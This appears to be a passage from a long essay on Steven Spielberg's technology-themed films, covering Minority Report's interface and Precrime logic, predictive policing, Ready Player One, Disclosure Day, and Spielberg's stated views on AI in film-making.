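Spielberg told Underkoffler to forget keyboards, mice and voice commands, which science fiction had used for thirty years, and asked for something like conducting an orchestra. In the film, Anderton stands at a curved glass screen in lighted gloves and uses his hands to pull images forward, enlarge them and push them aside. Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, describes how Underkoffler built a language of gestures from sign language, the signals of police assault teams and air traffic controllers,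 and hand signs used to teach music. He wrote a dictionary of the gestures and made training videos, although only a fraction of the language appears in the film. On the set, Spielberg explained what Anderton should do with the images, Underkoffler translated it into gestures, and Cruise performed them in front of empty glass. The effects artists added the images later.

Underkoffler also proposed a fault in which the display responds to an ordinary gesture as if it were a command. When a visitor holds out his hand, Anderton reaches to shake it, and all his data slides into a corner of the screen. The mistake makes the display more convincing, because the system responds to his movements in the same way whether or not he means to give a command.

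### How Precrime works

Three people called precogs, Agatha and the twin brothers Arthur and Dashiell, make Precrime's predictions. Their mothers were addicted to an early form of a street drug, and the children grew up dreaming of murders that then took place. Precrime keeps them drugged in a shallow pool. Computers record and display the precogs' visions but don't predict anything themselves.

The opening case shows the procedure:

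1. The precogs foresee a killing, and a machine carves the names of the victims and the killer on wooden balls. A red ball means a crime of passion, which leaves little time.
2. The visions give the time of the murder but not the place. Two outside witnesses, one of them a judge, watch by video link while Anderton searches the images for clues.
3. He works out the address from details of the houses and a merry-go-round in a park, and his team flies there.
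4. They burst in as Howard Marks, who has found his wife in bed with another man, raises a pair of scissors. They arrest him for the future murder of both.
5. An officer fits a band around his head that paralyzes him. He goes into storage, unconscious, with no trial and no release date.

After six years of Precrime, murder has almost disappeared from the city, and voters are about to decide whether to extend the program nationwide.

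Iris Hineman, the scientist whose research led to Precrime, tells Anderton that one of the three precogs occasionally sees a different future from the other two. This vision is the "minority report." Precrime destroys the record of it so that the public keeps believing the precogs are infallible, but the vision stays in the mind of the precog who had it, usually Agatha. Anderton abducts her to find his own minority report and learns that he does not have one.

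### The paradox of a prevented murder

Early in the film, Danny Witwer, a Justice Department agent sent to look for flaws in Precrime, objects that it arrests people who have broken no law. In response, Anderton rolls a ball along a desk, and Witwer catches it at the edge. Anderton argues that catching the ball does not change the fact that it was going to fall.

His answer replaces the prediction with a weaker claim. "Marks will kill his wife this morning" becomes false when the police stop him, but "Marks would have killed her if nobody had stopped him" can still be true. Nobody can check the weaker claim, because the arrest prevents the murder that would have confirmed it, and the outcome looks the same whether the vision was correct or mistaken. The fall in the murder rate is good evidence that Precrime stops many killers, but not that everyone it imprisons would have killed. Precrime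 also erases disagreements between the precogs, which would at least have pointed to the doubtful cases.

Marks's arrest is the easiest to defend, because he has already raised the scissors and any police officer would be right to grab him. Even then, the vision justifies stopping him more clearly than it justifies locking him up for life. Arresting Anderton is harder to defend, because the precogs name him as Leo Crow's killer about 36 hours ahead, when he has never met Crow and has no wish to harm him.

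Anderton also differs from the ball because he can find out what is supposed to happen. He looks for Crow only because of the prediction. In Crow's hotel room he sees photographs of his missing son and is ready to shoot, but Agatha tells him that he can still choose, and he begins to read Crow his rights instead. Crow, who needs to die so that his family will be paid, then pulls the gun against himself and it goes off. His death looks almost exactly as the precogs saw it, but it is not a murder.

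Dick handled the same problem more neatly in his story. One precog foresees that Anderton will kill Kaplan. The second accounts for Anderton reading that prediction and foresees that he will hold back. The third also accounts for the second report and foresees that he will kill Kaplan after all. Two reports predict murder, so the machine counts a majority, although they describe different futures. A prediction that reaches its subject can be right only if he would still do the thing after hearing it. Precrime arrested people without first telling them what it had predicted, and a warning by telephone might have been enough to stop some of them.

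### How the director gets away with murder

Burgess, the director of Precrime, evades the system without altering any of the visions. Agatha's mother, Anne Lively, gave her up and later wanted her back, and losing Agatha would have ended Precrime. Burgess hired a man to drown Lively. The precogs foresaw it, and the police arrested the man and left. Burgess, dressed like him, then drowned Lively in the same place and way. The precogs saw this murder too, but they sometimes replay an old vision, and the technicians had learned to delete such "echoes." The technicians mistook the second vision for an echo of the first.

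Witwer notices that the ripples on the water run in different directions in the two recordings, so they must show different moments. He tells Burgess, who shoots him, knowing that the precogs see nothing while Agatha is away. Burgess had also hired Crow and planted the photographs when Anderton began asking about Lively.

Burgess's scheme could work even if every prediction was accurate. He knew which records the staff threw away, he had the authority to direct an investigation, and everyone trusted Precrime too much to believe an accused man's denials. Keeping the deleted recordings where an outsider could compare them might have stopped him. The precogs later predict that he will kill Anderton. If he does, he will prove Precrime right and become its prisoner, but sparing Anderton would prove it wrong. Burgess shoots himself, and Precrime closes.

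### Spielberg on surveillance in 2002

Cruise and Spielberg had finished shooting before the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the film opened in June 2002, while the United States was detaining terrorism suspects and widening police powers. Spielberg said in CNN's *Interview With Steven Spielberg* (2002) that the film reflected his concern about "our right to privacy." He told Cawthorne (2002), in *Steven Spielberg*, that science fiction "loves to warn."

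Spielberg supported the new powers, though someone who had seen only the film might have expected him to oppose them. In Moving Picture Show's *Steven Spielberg & Tom Cruise* (2002), he said he did not want to pull back the "far-reaching powers" of the FBI and the CIA in a time of war, and compared them with Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. He worried that the government would keep the powers after the danger had passed, in which case people would have to go back to the campuses and hold up signs. Cruise favored personal freedom in the same interview. Spielberg told the NZ Herald that some round-ups of suspects were unjustified but many were "absolutely necessary."

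Proyect (2002), in *A minority report on Minority Report*, accused Spielberg of defending civil liberties in the abstract and abandoning them when people most needed them. That is a little unfair, since Spielberg wanted the powers to end and told *The New York Times* that the film was about where to draw the line. But Precrime also begins as an emergency measure that works. The film's case against it is that it imprisons people who have done nothing, which would still be true if the measure were temporary.

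### Reception

The film grossed about $358 million worldwide on a budget of $102 million, roughly $120 million more than *A.I.* made. Senses of Cinema's *Minority Report* contrasts the film's excellent reviews with the largely negative response to *A.I.* Ebert praised Spielberg for using the new technology as a workman uses tools, whereas other directors tried to make their films out of it. Lexus, Nokia and other companies paid a reported $25 million to appear in the film, which shows their advertisements as intrusive.

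### Gesture control and personal advertising

People who knew the field recognized much of the film's technology when it came out, though the film has a reputation for predicting the future. VICE News' *what minority report got right about the future* credits the film's experts with a "freakish number" of correct predictions, including gesture control and invasive advertising. But Wright (2002), in *demoware on a Spielberg budget*, an admiring review by an interface designer, found none of the interface ideas particularly new and named MIT, IBM, Stanford and the research center PARC as likely sources. Lanier noted that specialists already considered the gloves out of date. By 1980, MIT researchers had built a system that let a user move shapes on a wall-sized display by pointing and speaking.

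The film brought gesture control publicity and money. Kirby calls its display a "diegetic prototype," a technology that works only inside a story but persuades audiences that it could exist and that they would want it. After the release, companies asked Underkoffler and McDowell whether the display was real and, if not, whether they could pay to have it built. Underkoffler founded Oblong Industries, made a working version and won a development contract from the arms manufacturer Raytheon. Kirby relies heavily on Underkoffler, who had a company to promote and therefore a reason to stress the film's role, but the order of events supports his account.

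The film's gesture-controlled display did not prove useful in an office. Glenhaber and Sridharan, who studied how *Wired* wrote about the film between 2002 and 2020, found that gesture control did best in video games, where people want to move about. Cruise had to use the display for only a few scenes, but a reviewer of one desktop version pointed out that nobody wants to wave their hands around at work all day.

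The case that the film inspired targeted advertising is weaker. Billboards scan Anderton's eyes and call him by name, and after his eye transplant a hologram in a Gap store greets him as Mr. Yamamoto, the previous owner of his eyes. Gentile (2002) reported in *In the future, eyes are the window to the wallet* that eye-scanning cash machines and thumbprint checkouts already existed, though talking billboards did not. Online shops were already recommending products based on a customer's past purchases. In Glenhaber and Sridharan's survey, none of the later advertising systems that the press compared with the film identified people by their retinas. Most tracked a phone or a tag. The film gave people a way to describe being tracked by advertisers, but the industry had its own reasons for tracking them.

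### Predictive policing

Journalists also compare Precrime with predictive policing, the use of software to estimate where crime is likely or who may be involved in it, but Precrime only slightly resembles it. The precogs see a particular murder, with names and a time, and need no information about the killer's past. Predictive policing software calculates probabilities using only past records, so flaws in those records affect its predictions. Scannell's *This is Not Minority Report* discusses the activist Shaun King's argument that data from racist policing will produce racist predictions. That problem hardly arises in the film because the precogs' visions aren't based on earlier arrests.

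In 2013 Chicago police used a computer model to list the 426 people it rated most at risk of gun violence. The model checked arrest records for whether a person had been arrested with a murder victim, or with someone else who had been arrested with one. Commanders received the names but little guidance on how to use them. Jessica Saunders and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being listed did not make people less likely to be shot or killed, but it made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to look for suspects.

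Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago over about a year, three were on the list. Those three were 0.7 percent of the people listed, dozens of times the citywide murder rate, so the model had identified people in real danger. But it missed more than 99 percent of the victims. Chicago revised the model several times and dropped it in 2019. Unlike Precrime, the police had left comparable people alone, so the researchers could tell that the list was not protecting anyone.

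Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts of where crime will happen.

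## Ready Player One, Disclosure Day and his views on AI in film-making

After *Minority Report*, Spielberg did not direct another film about an imagined technology for sixteen years, though he came close twice. *Eagle Eye* (2008) began as his idea, drawn from an Isaac Asimov story about a computer that predicts crimes. He considered directing it but was busy with the fourth Indiana Jones film, so D. J. Caruso directed and Spielberg was an executive producer. In the film, a Pentagon computer uses phones, traffic lights and cranes to force two strangers into a plot to kill the president. Spielberg did sign on to direct *Robopocalypse*, based on Daniel H. Wilson's novel about a robot uprising. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010), where Wilson had earned his doctorate, reported that shooting would begin in January 2012. In January 2013 DreamWorks postponed the film indefinitely, and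 Reuters' *Spielberg postpones expensive sci-fi film 'Robopocalypse'* (2013) cites a source who said that he disliked both the script and the budget. In JoBlo's *Steven Spielberg on why Robopocalypse didn’t happen*, he calls the film "a company-ender" and gives its cost as the reason it wasn't made.

### The OASIS and the contest to own it

*Ready Player One* (2018) is based on a 2011 novel by Ernest Cline, who wrote the script with Zak Penn. Christopher Nolan turned the film down before Spielberg signed on in July 2015.

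In 2045, Wade Watts, a teenage orphan, lives with his aunt in the Stacks, a slum of trailers piled on one another in Columbus, Ohio. Like much of humanity, he spends his days in the OASIS, a virtual world that people enter with a headset and gloves. Each user has an avatar, a digital body that doesn't have to look like their real one. Wade's best friend there, a huge male cyborg called Aech, turns out to be a woman named Helen.

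James Halliday, who created the OASIS with his partner, Ogden Morrow, has died and left it to whoever finds an "Easter egg," a secret that a programmer hides in a game. Three challenges lead to the egg, and the way to solve them is to study Halliday:

1. Nobody can finish the first challenge, a car race through New York. Wade searches an archive of Halliday's life for a clue, then wins by driving backward from the starting line.
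2. For the second, players enter a copy of the hotel in Stanley Kubrick's *The Shining*. They have to find Kira, whom Halliday loved but never pursued and who married Morrow, and ask her to dance.
3. The third is an old Atari game, *Adventure*. Beating the game is useless. The player has to find the hidden room where its programmer, Warren Robinett, put his name.

Wade's main rival is a company, Innovative Online Industries (IOI), which pays many players to hunt for the egg. Its chief executive, Nolan Sorrento, wants to fill the OASIS with advertising, and tells colleagues that ads could take up 80 percent of a user's field of vision before they cause seizures. IOI would then control nearly everything its customers saw, whereas the advertisers in *Minority Report* had to identify Anderton in a crowd by his eyes. IOI also profits from debt by making people who owe it money work in "loyalty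 centers" until they have repaid it. It seizes Samantha Cook, another of Wade's friends, for what her dead father owed. When Wade refuses a bribe, Sorrento has his home blown up, which kills Wade's aunt.

Wade wins, and Halliday's avatar offers him a contract for the OASIS. Wade recognizes it as the one Halliday used to push Morrow out of the company, and he passes the last test by refusing to sign. He then shares the OASIS with his four friends and takes Morrow on as a consultant. The police arrest Sorrento, the loyalty centers close, and the new owners shut the OASIS on Tuesdays and Thursdays so that people spend more time in the real world.

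That ending gets rid of the advertising and the forced labor, but the Stacks remain, as does the poverty that made people want to escape. The OASIS is still private property. Its users didn't choose the five owners and can't remove them, and anyone who earns a living there has just lost two working days a week. Because the five mean well, the film doesn't need to address what users could do about owners with worse intentions.

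### Directing inside a digital set

Spielberg made the OASIS scenes with motion capture, which he had also used on *The Adventures of Tintin*. Cameras track an actor's movements, and a computer transfers them to a digital character. The actors perform on a nearly bare stage, so the director has no scenery to look at or arrange them in. Cruise had faced much the same problem with the empty glass in *Minority Report*.

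For *Ready Player One*, the effects company Digital Domain built virtual sets that ran on game engines, the software that draws a video game's images as the player moves. Spielberg put on a headset to walk around a set and had it changed before he filmed there. The engine kept running while the actors performed, so he could see at least a rough version of the digital world as he directed them and chose his angles. Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) then turned the results into finished images.

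Spielberg shot *Ready Player One* in England between June and September 2016, but the effects took far longer. ILM produced about 900 shots, and Digital Domain produced another 300, mostly for scenes set in the real world. Spielberg met with ILM three days a week for three hours at a time, and called the film his most difficult since *Saving Private Ryan*. He and the artists wrote each famous character's name on a card and spent hours assigning the cards to scenes.

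Recreating the hotel from *The Shining* was the most exacting job. Cline's novel used *Blade Runner* at this point in the story, but the producers of that film's sequel, then in production, refused permission. Penn and Cline proposed Kubrick's film instead and were surprised when Spielberg agreed. ILM rebuilt most of the hotel digitally from a high-quality scan of the film and Kubrick's own blueprints, which let Spielberg place his camera where Kubrick never had. The artists then added film grain so the new shots would match the original film.

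Spielberg liked the virtual reality headset as a director's tool but distrusted it as a way to watch a story. At the Cannes festival in May 2016, a month before filming began on Ready Player One, he called virtual reality "a dangerous medium." He was concerned about storytelling, rather than the addiction and loneliness his film would show, because viewers who can look wherever they like may stop following the director.

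### Nostalgia and escape

The OASIS is full of pop culture from the 1970s and 1980s, and reviewers counted more than a hundred references to films, games, toys and songs. Spielberg estimated that the production got the rights to about 80 percent of what it wanted. It could not get the rights to his own *Close Encounters* from Columbia Pictures. He also removed many references to his own work to avoid looking vain. Cline had to talk him into keeping the DeLorean from *Back to the Future*, and Spielberg agreed because he had only produced that film.

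*Ready Player One* is about people who hide from a ruined world in old entertainment, and some critics objected that the film offers its audience the same escape. Alonso Duralde of TheWrap came out "irritated with my own cultural past." Alissa Wilkinson of Vox admired the detail of the OASIS, but noted that the heroes fight to save their escape from reality and seem to care less about reality itself.

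Halliday is the best answer to them. He built the OASIS, knew more trivia than anyone, and died regretting the woman he did not pursue and the friend he drove away. His contest forces players to look at those failures. IOI employs a room of experts on his favorite games but loses because Wade and Samantha work out what he regretted. The critic Matt Zoller Seitz, who found the film a fascinating mess, thinks Spielberg gets too little credit for "making sad films that most people interpret as happy."

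I would call that half an answer if the film did not so plainly enjoy itself.

The chases and battles in the OASIS are far livelier than anything in Columbus, and the player who understands that Halliday wasted his life on the OASIS wins ownership of it. The decision to close it two days a week, which is not in Cline's novel, only slightly offsets the appeal the film gives the virtual world.

*Ready Player One* still drew large audiences. It grossed about $607 million worldwide on a budget of $155–175 million, more than *A.I.* and *Minority Report* combined, and over three-quarters of that came from outside the United States and Canada. A sequel is in development, with Spielberg as producer but not director.

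Technology companies liked the idea of the OASIS even before the film. Oculus, the headset maker that Facebook bought in 2014, gave new employees copies of the novel. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on headsets and the "metaverse," a shared virtual world much like the OASIS. When Apple announced its Vision Pro headset in 2023, part of its promotional video closely resembled Wade putting on his headset. The public was less keen, and in January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the jobs in its headset division and moved money toward smart glasses. The online worlds that do draw huge crowds work on an ordinary phone. One of them, Roblox, ran a contest to promote Spielberg's film.

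### Disclosure Day

*Disclosure Day*, which opened in the United States on June 12, 2026, is more about hidden evidence than a machine. Spielberg became interested in UFOs again after a 2017 *New York Times* article on a secret Pentagon program to study them. In the summer of 2023 he wrote a treatment of 50 to 60 pages, and David Koepp, who also wrote *Jurassic Park*, wrote 42 drafts based on it.

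Daniel Kellner (Josh O'Connor) is a cybersecurity specialist at Wardex, a government contractor. Wardex has concealed the existence of extraterrestrials since 1947, held some of them captive and copied their technology. Daniel steals its archive of films and documents. Margaret Fairchild (Emily Blunt), a television weather presenter in Kansas City, finds that she can read people's thoughts, and during a live forecast she starts speaking a language that nobody recognizes. Daniel understands it. Extraterrestrials had abducted them both when they were ten and given them powers that work together.

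With a nuclear war about to start, they and a group of Wardex defectors get into Margaret's station and broadcast the archive. People all over the world stop to watch, and the war seems to halt. Then one of the defectors leads an elderly extraterrestrial into the studio. It whispers a message to Daniel, who passes it to Margaret. The film ends as she turns to the camera and says, "Listen."

Most reviews of *Disclosure Day* were good, especially about Blunt's performance. David Rooney of *The Hollywood Reporter* called the film "spellbinding," while Nicholas Barber of the BBC called it "a flimsy, outdated car-chase thriller." Audiences gave it a B in CinemaScore's survey, and the American Film Institute named it one of its ten films of the year. It grossed about $247 million worldwide, the most for a Spielberg film since *Ready Player One*. It cost $115 million to make and about $80 million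 to market, and cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so the theatrical run alone probably did not cover those costs.

### Would anyone believe the footage?

404 Media's *Disclosure Day's Delusion* (2026) calls the film fun but its ending absurd. It argues that viewers in 2026, who see AI-generated video every day and don't trust television news, would immediately dismiss the archive as AI, a hoax or propaganda. The film tries to address this by having the news networks run the footage through an AI detector, which finds it genuine. But the article argues that detectors are often wrong, and that anyone who dislikes one detector's result can find another that gives a different result.

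The article also notes that the Pentagon has already released real UFO videos, and most people showed little interest. Footage of people torturing and killing one another is easy to find and has not brought the world together, so it is hard to see why watching an extraterrestrial suffer would.

The comparison with the Pentagon's videos is a little unfair, because they show blurry objects in the sky, while Wardex's archive shows bodies and living captives. Still, clearer pictures might just look more computer-generated. The best evidence in the film is the extraterrestrial in the studio, but it appears after the world is already convinced, and everyone outside the building sees it only on a screen. Scientists could settle the matter by examining it in person, but that would take weeks, and the plot leaves only minutes.

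Admirers of the film value its hope. Francesca Steele of *The i Paper* praised its "very Spielbergian hopefulness for human empathy," and Spielberg told the podcast *The Daily* that empathy was what society most needed to preserve. That hope is a better defense against the point about torture footage than against the point about fakes, because people have to believe the pictures before they can care about what they show.

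### Spielberg on AI in film-making

Blunt's scene in the unknown language led to a dispute over whether Spielberg had planned to use AI. She said the production told her AI would enhance her voice afterward. She invented the sounds herself instead and performed them in a single four-minute take. Spielberg denied her account and said he "would never have used AI" on the film.

He had taken much the same position at the South by Southwest festival in March 2026. RTÉ's *Steven Spielberg says AI cannot replace creativity* quotes him as saying, "I've never used AI on any of my films yet," and that in his writers' room "all the seats are occupied." He favored AI in many fields, but not "if it replaces a creative individual." RTÉ treated this as a firm limit. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) used the same remark as an example of directors softening their tone,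 while Netflix was buying an AI company founded by Ben Affleck. The word "yet" gives both readings some support.

He was more specific in May, on the podcast Michelle Obama hosts with her brother, Craig Robinson. According to the Press Association, he thought AI could help solve medical problems and could "save us a lot of legwork" in scouting locations. He did not want it to write a character's dialogue or choose where the camera goes. No Film School's *Steven Spielberg Draws a Hard Line on AI* also quotes him refusing to let it tell him he has the wrong antagonist. He accepted that a production designer could use it as one of many tools, so long as it never had "the final word on anything creative."

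This is slightly more permissive than what he said a year earlier. The Star's *No AI for 'A.I.' director* (2025) reports that on June 26, 2025, at the opening of a theater named after him on the Universal lot, he said he did not want AI as a "non-human collaborator" in working out his ideas. A designer who asks a program for twenty versions of a room and picks one still makes the final decision, but has used the program much like a collaborator.

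One of his reasons is concern about jobs. In the same 2025 interview, he recalled that the CGI in *Jurassic Park* had made some animators' careers obsolete, and said this made him sensitive to what AI might do. His other reason is the soul, which he told the podcast no algorithm could replace. He does not believe that machines can be sentient, although he made David a lovable character. The two reasons lead to different rules. Concern for jobs ought to extend to location scouts, whose work also requires judgment, but he is happy to let AI do their legwork. The argument from the soul applies only to work he considers creative, which is where he draws the line.

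His earlier remarks were gloomier. Business Insider's *Steven Spielberg and Noam Chomsky say AI is soulless and scary* (2023) covered his March 2023 interview on *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, in which he said he loved art that people made with digital tools. But Fox News quotes him as saying that the thought of machines writing books, films and music "terrifies me." He joked that AI would turn out like the *Twilight Zone* episode in which seemingly friendly aliens arrive with a book called *To Serve Man*, which proves to be a cookbook.

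Spielberg has said little about AI's dangers outside the arts. In the Colbert interview, discussed in No Film School's *What Every Filmmaker Can Learn From Spielberg’s Take on AI*, he complained briefly that the people building AI were "climbing a mountain" to get to the top without asking whether it would serve humanity. JoBlo's *Steven Spielberg talks about the impending Robopocalypse* reports that more than a decade earlier, while promoting *War Horse*, he described *Robopocalypse* as a film about what happens when technology "becomes smarter than we are." He thought that theme grew more relevant every year, but he was describing a plot. His detailed comments on AI are nearly always about who writes, designs and directs.

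George Lucas, Spielberg's friend and partner on the Indiana Jones films, is much less troubled by AI. At Cannes in May 2024, he called its use in film-making inevitable and compared resisting it to insisting on horses after cars had arrived.
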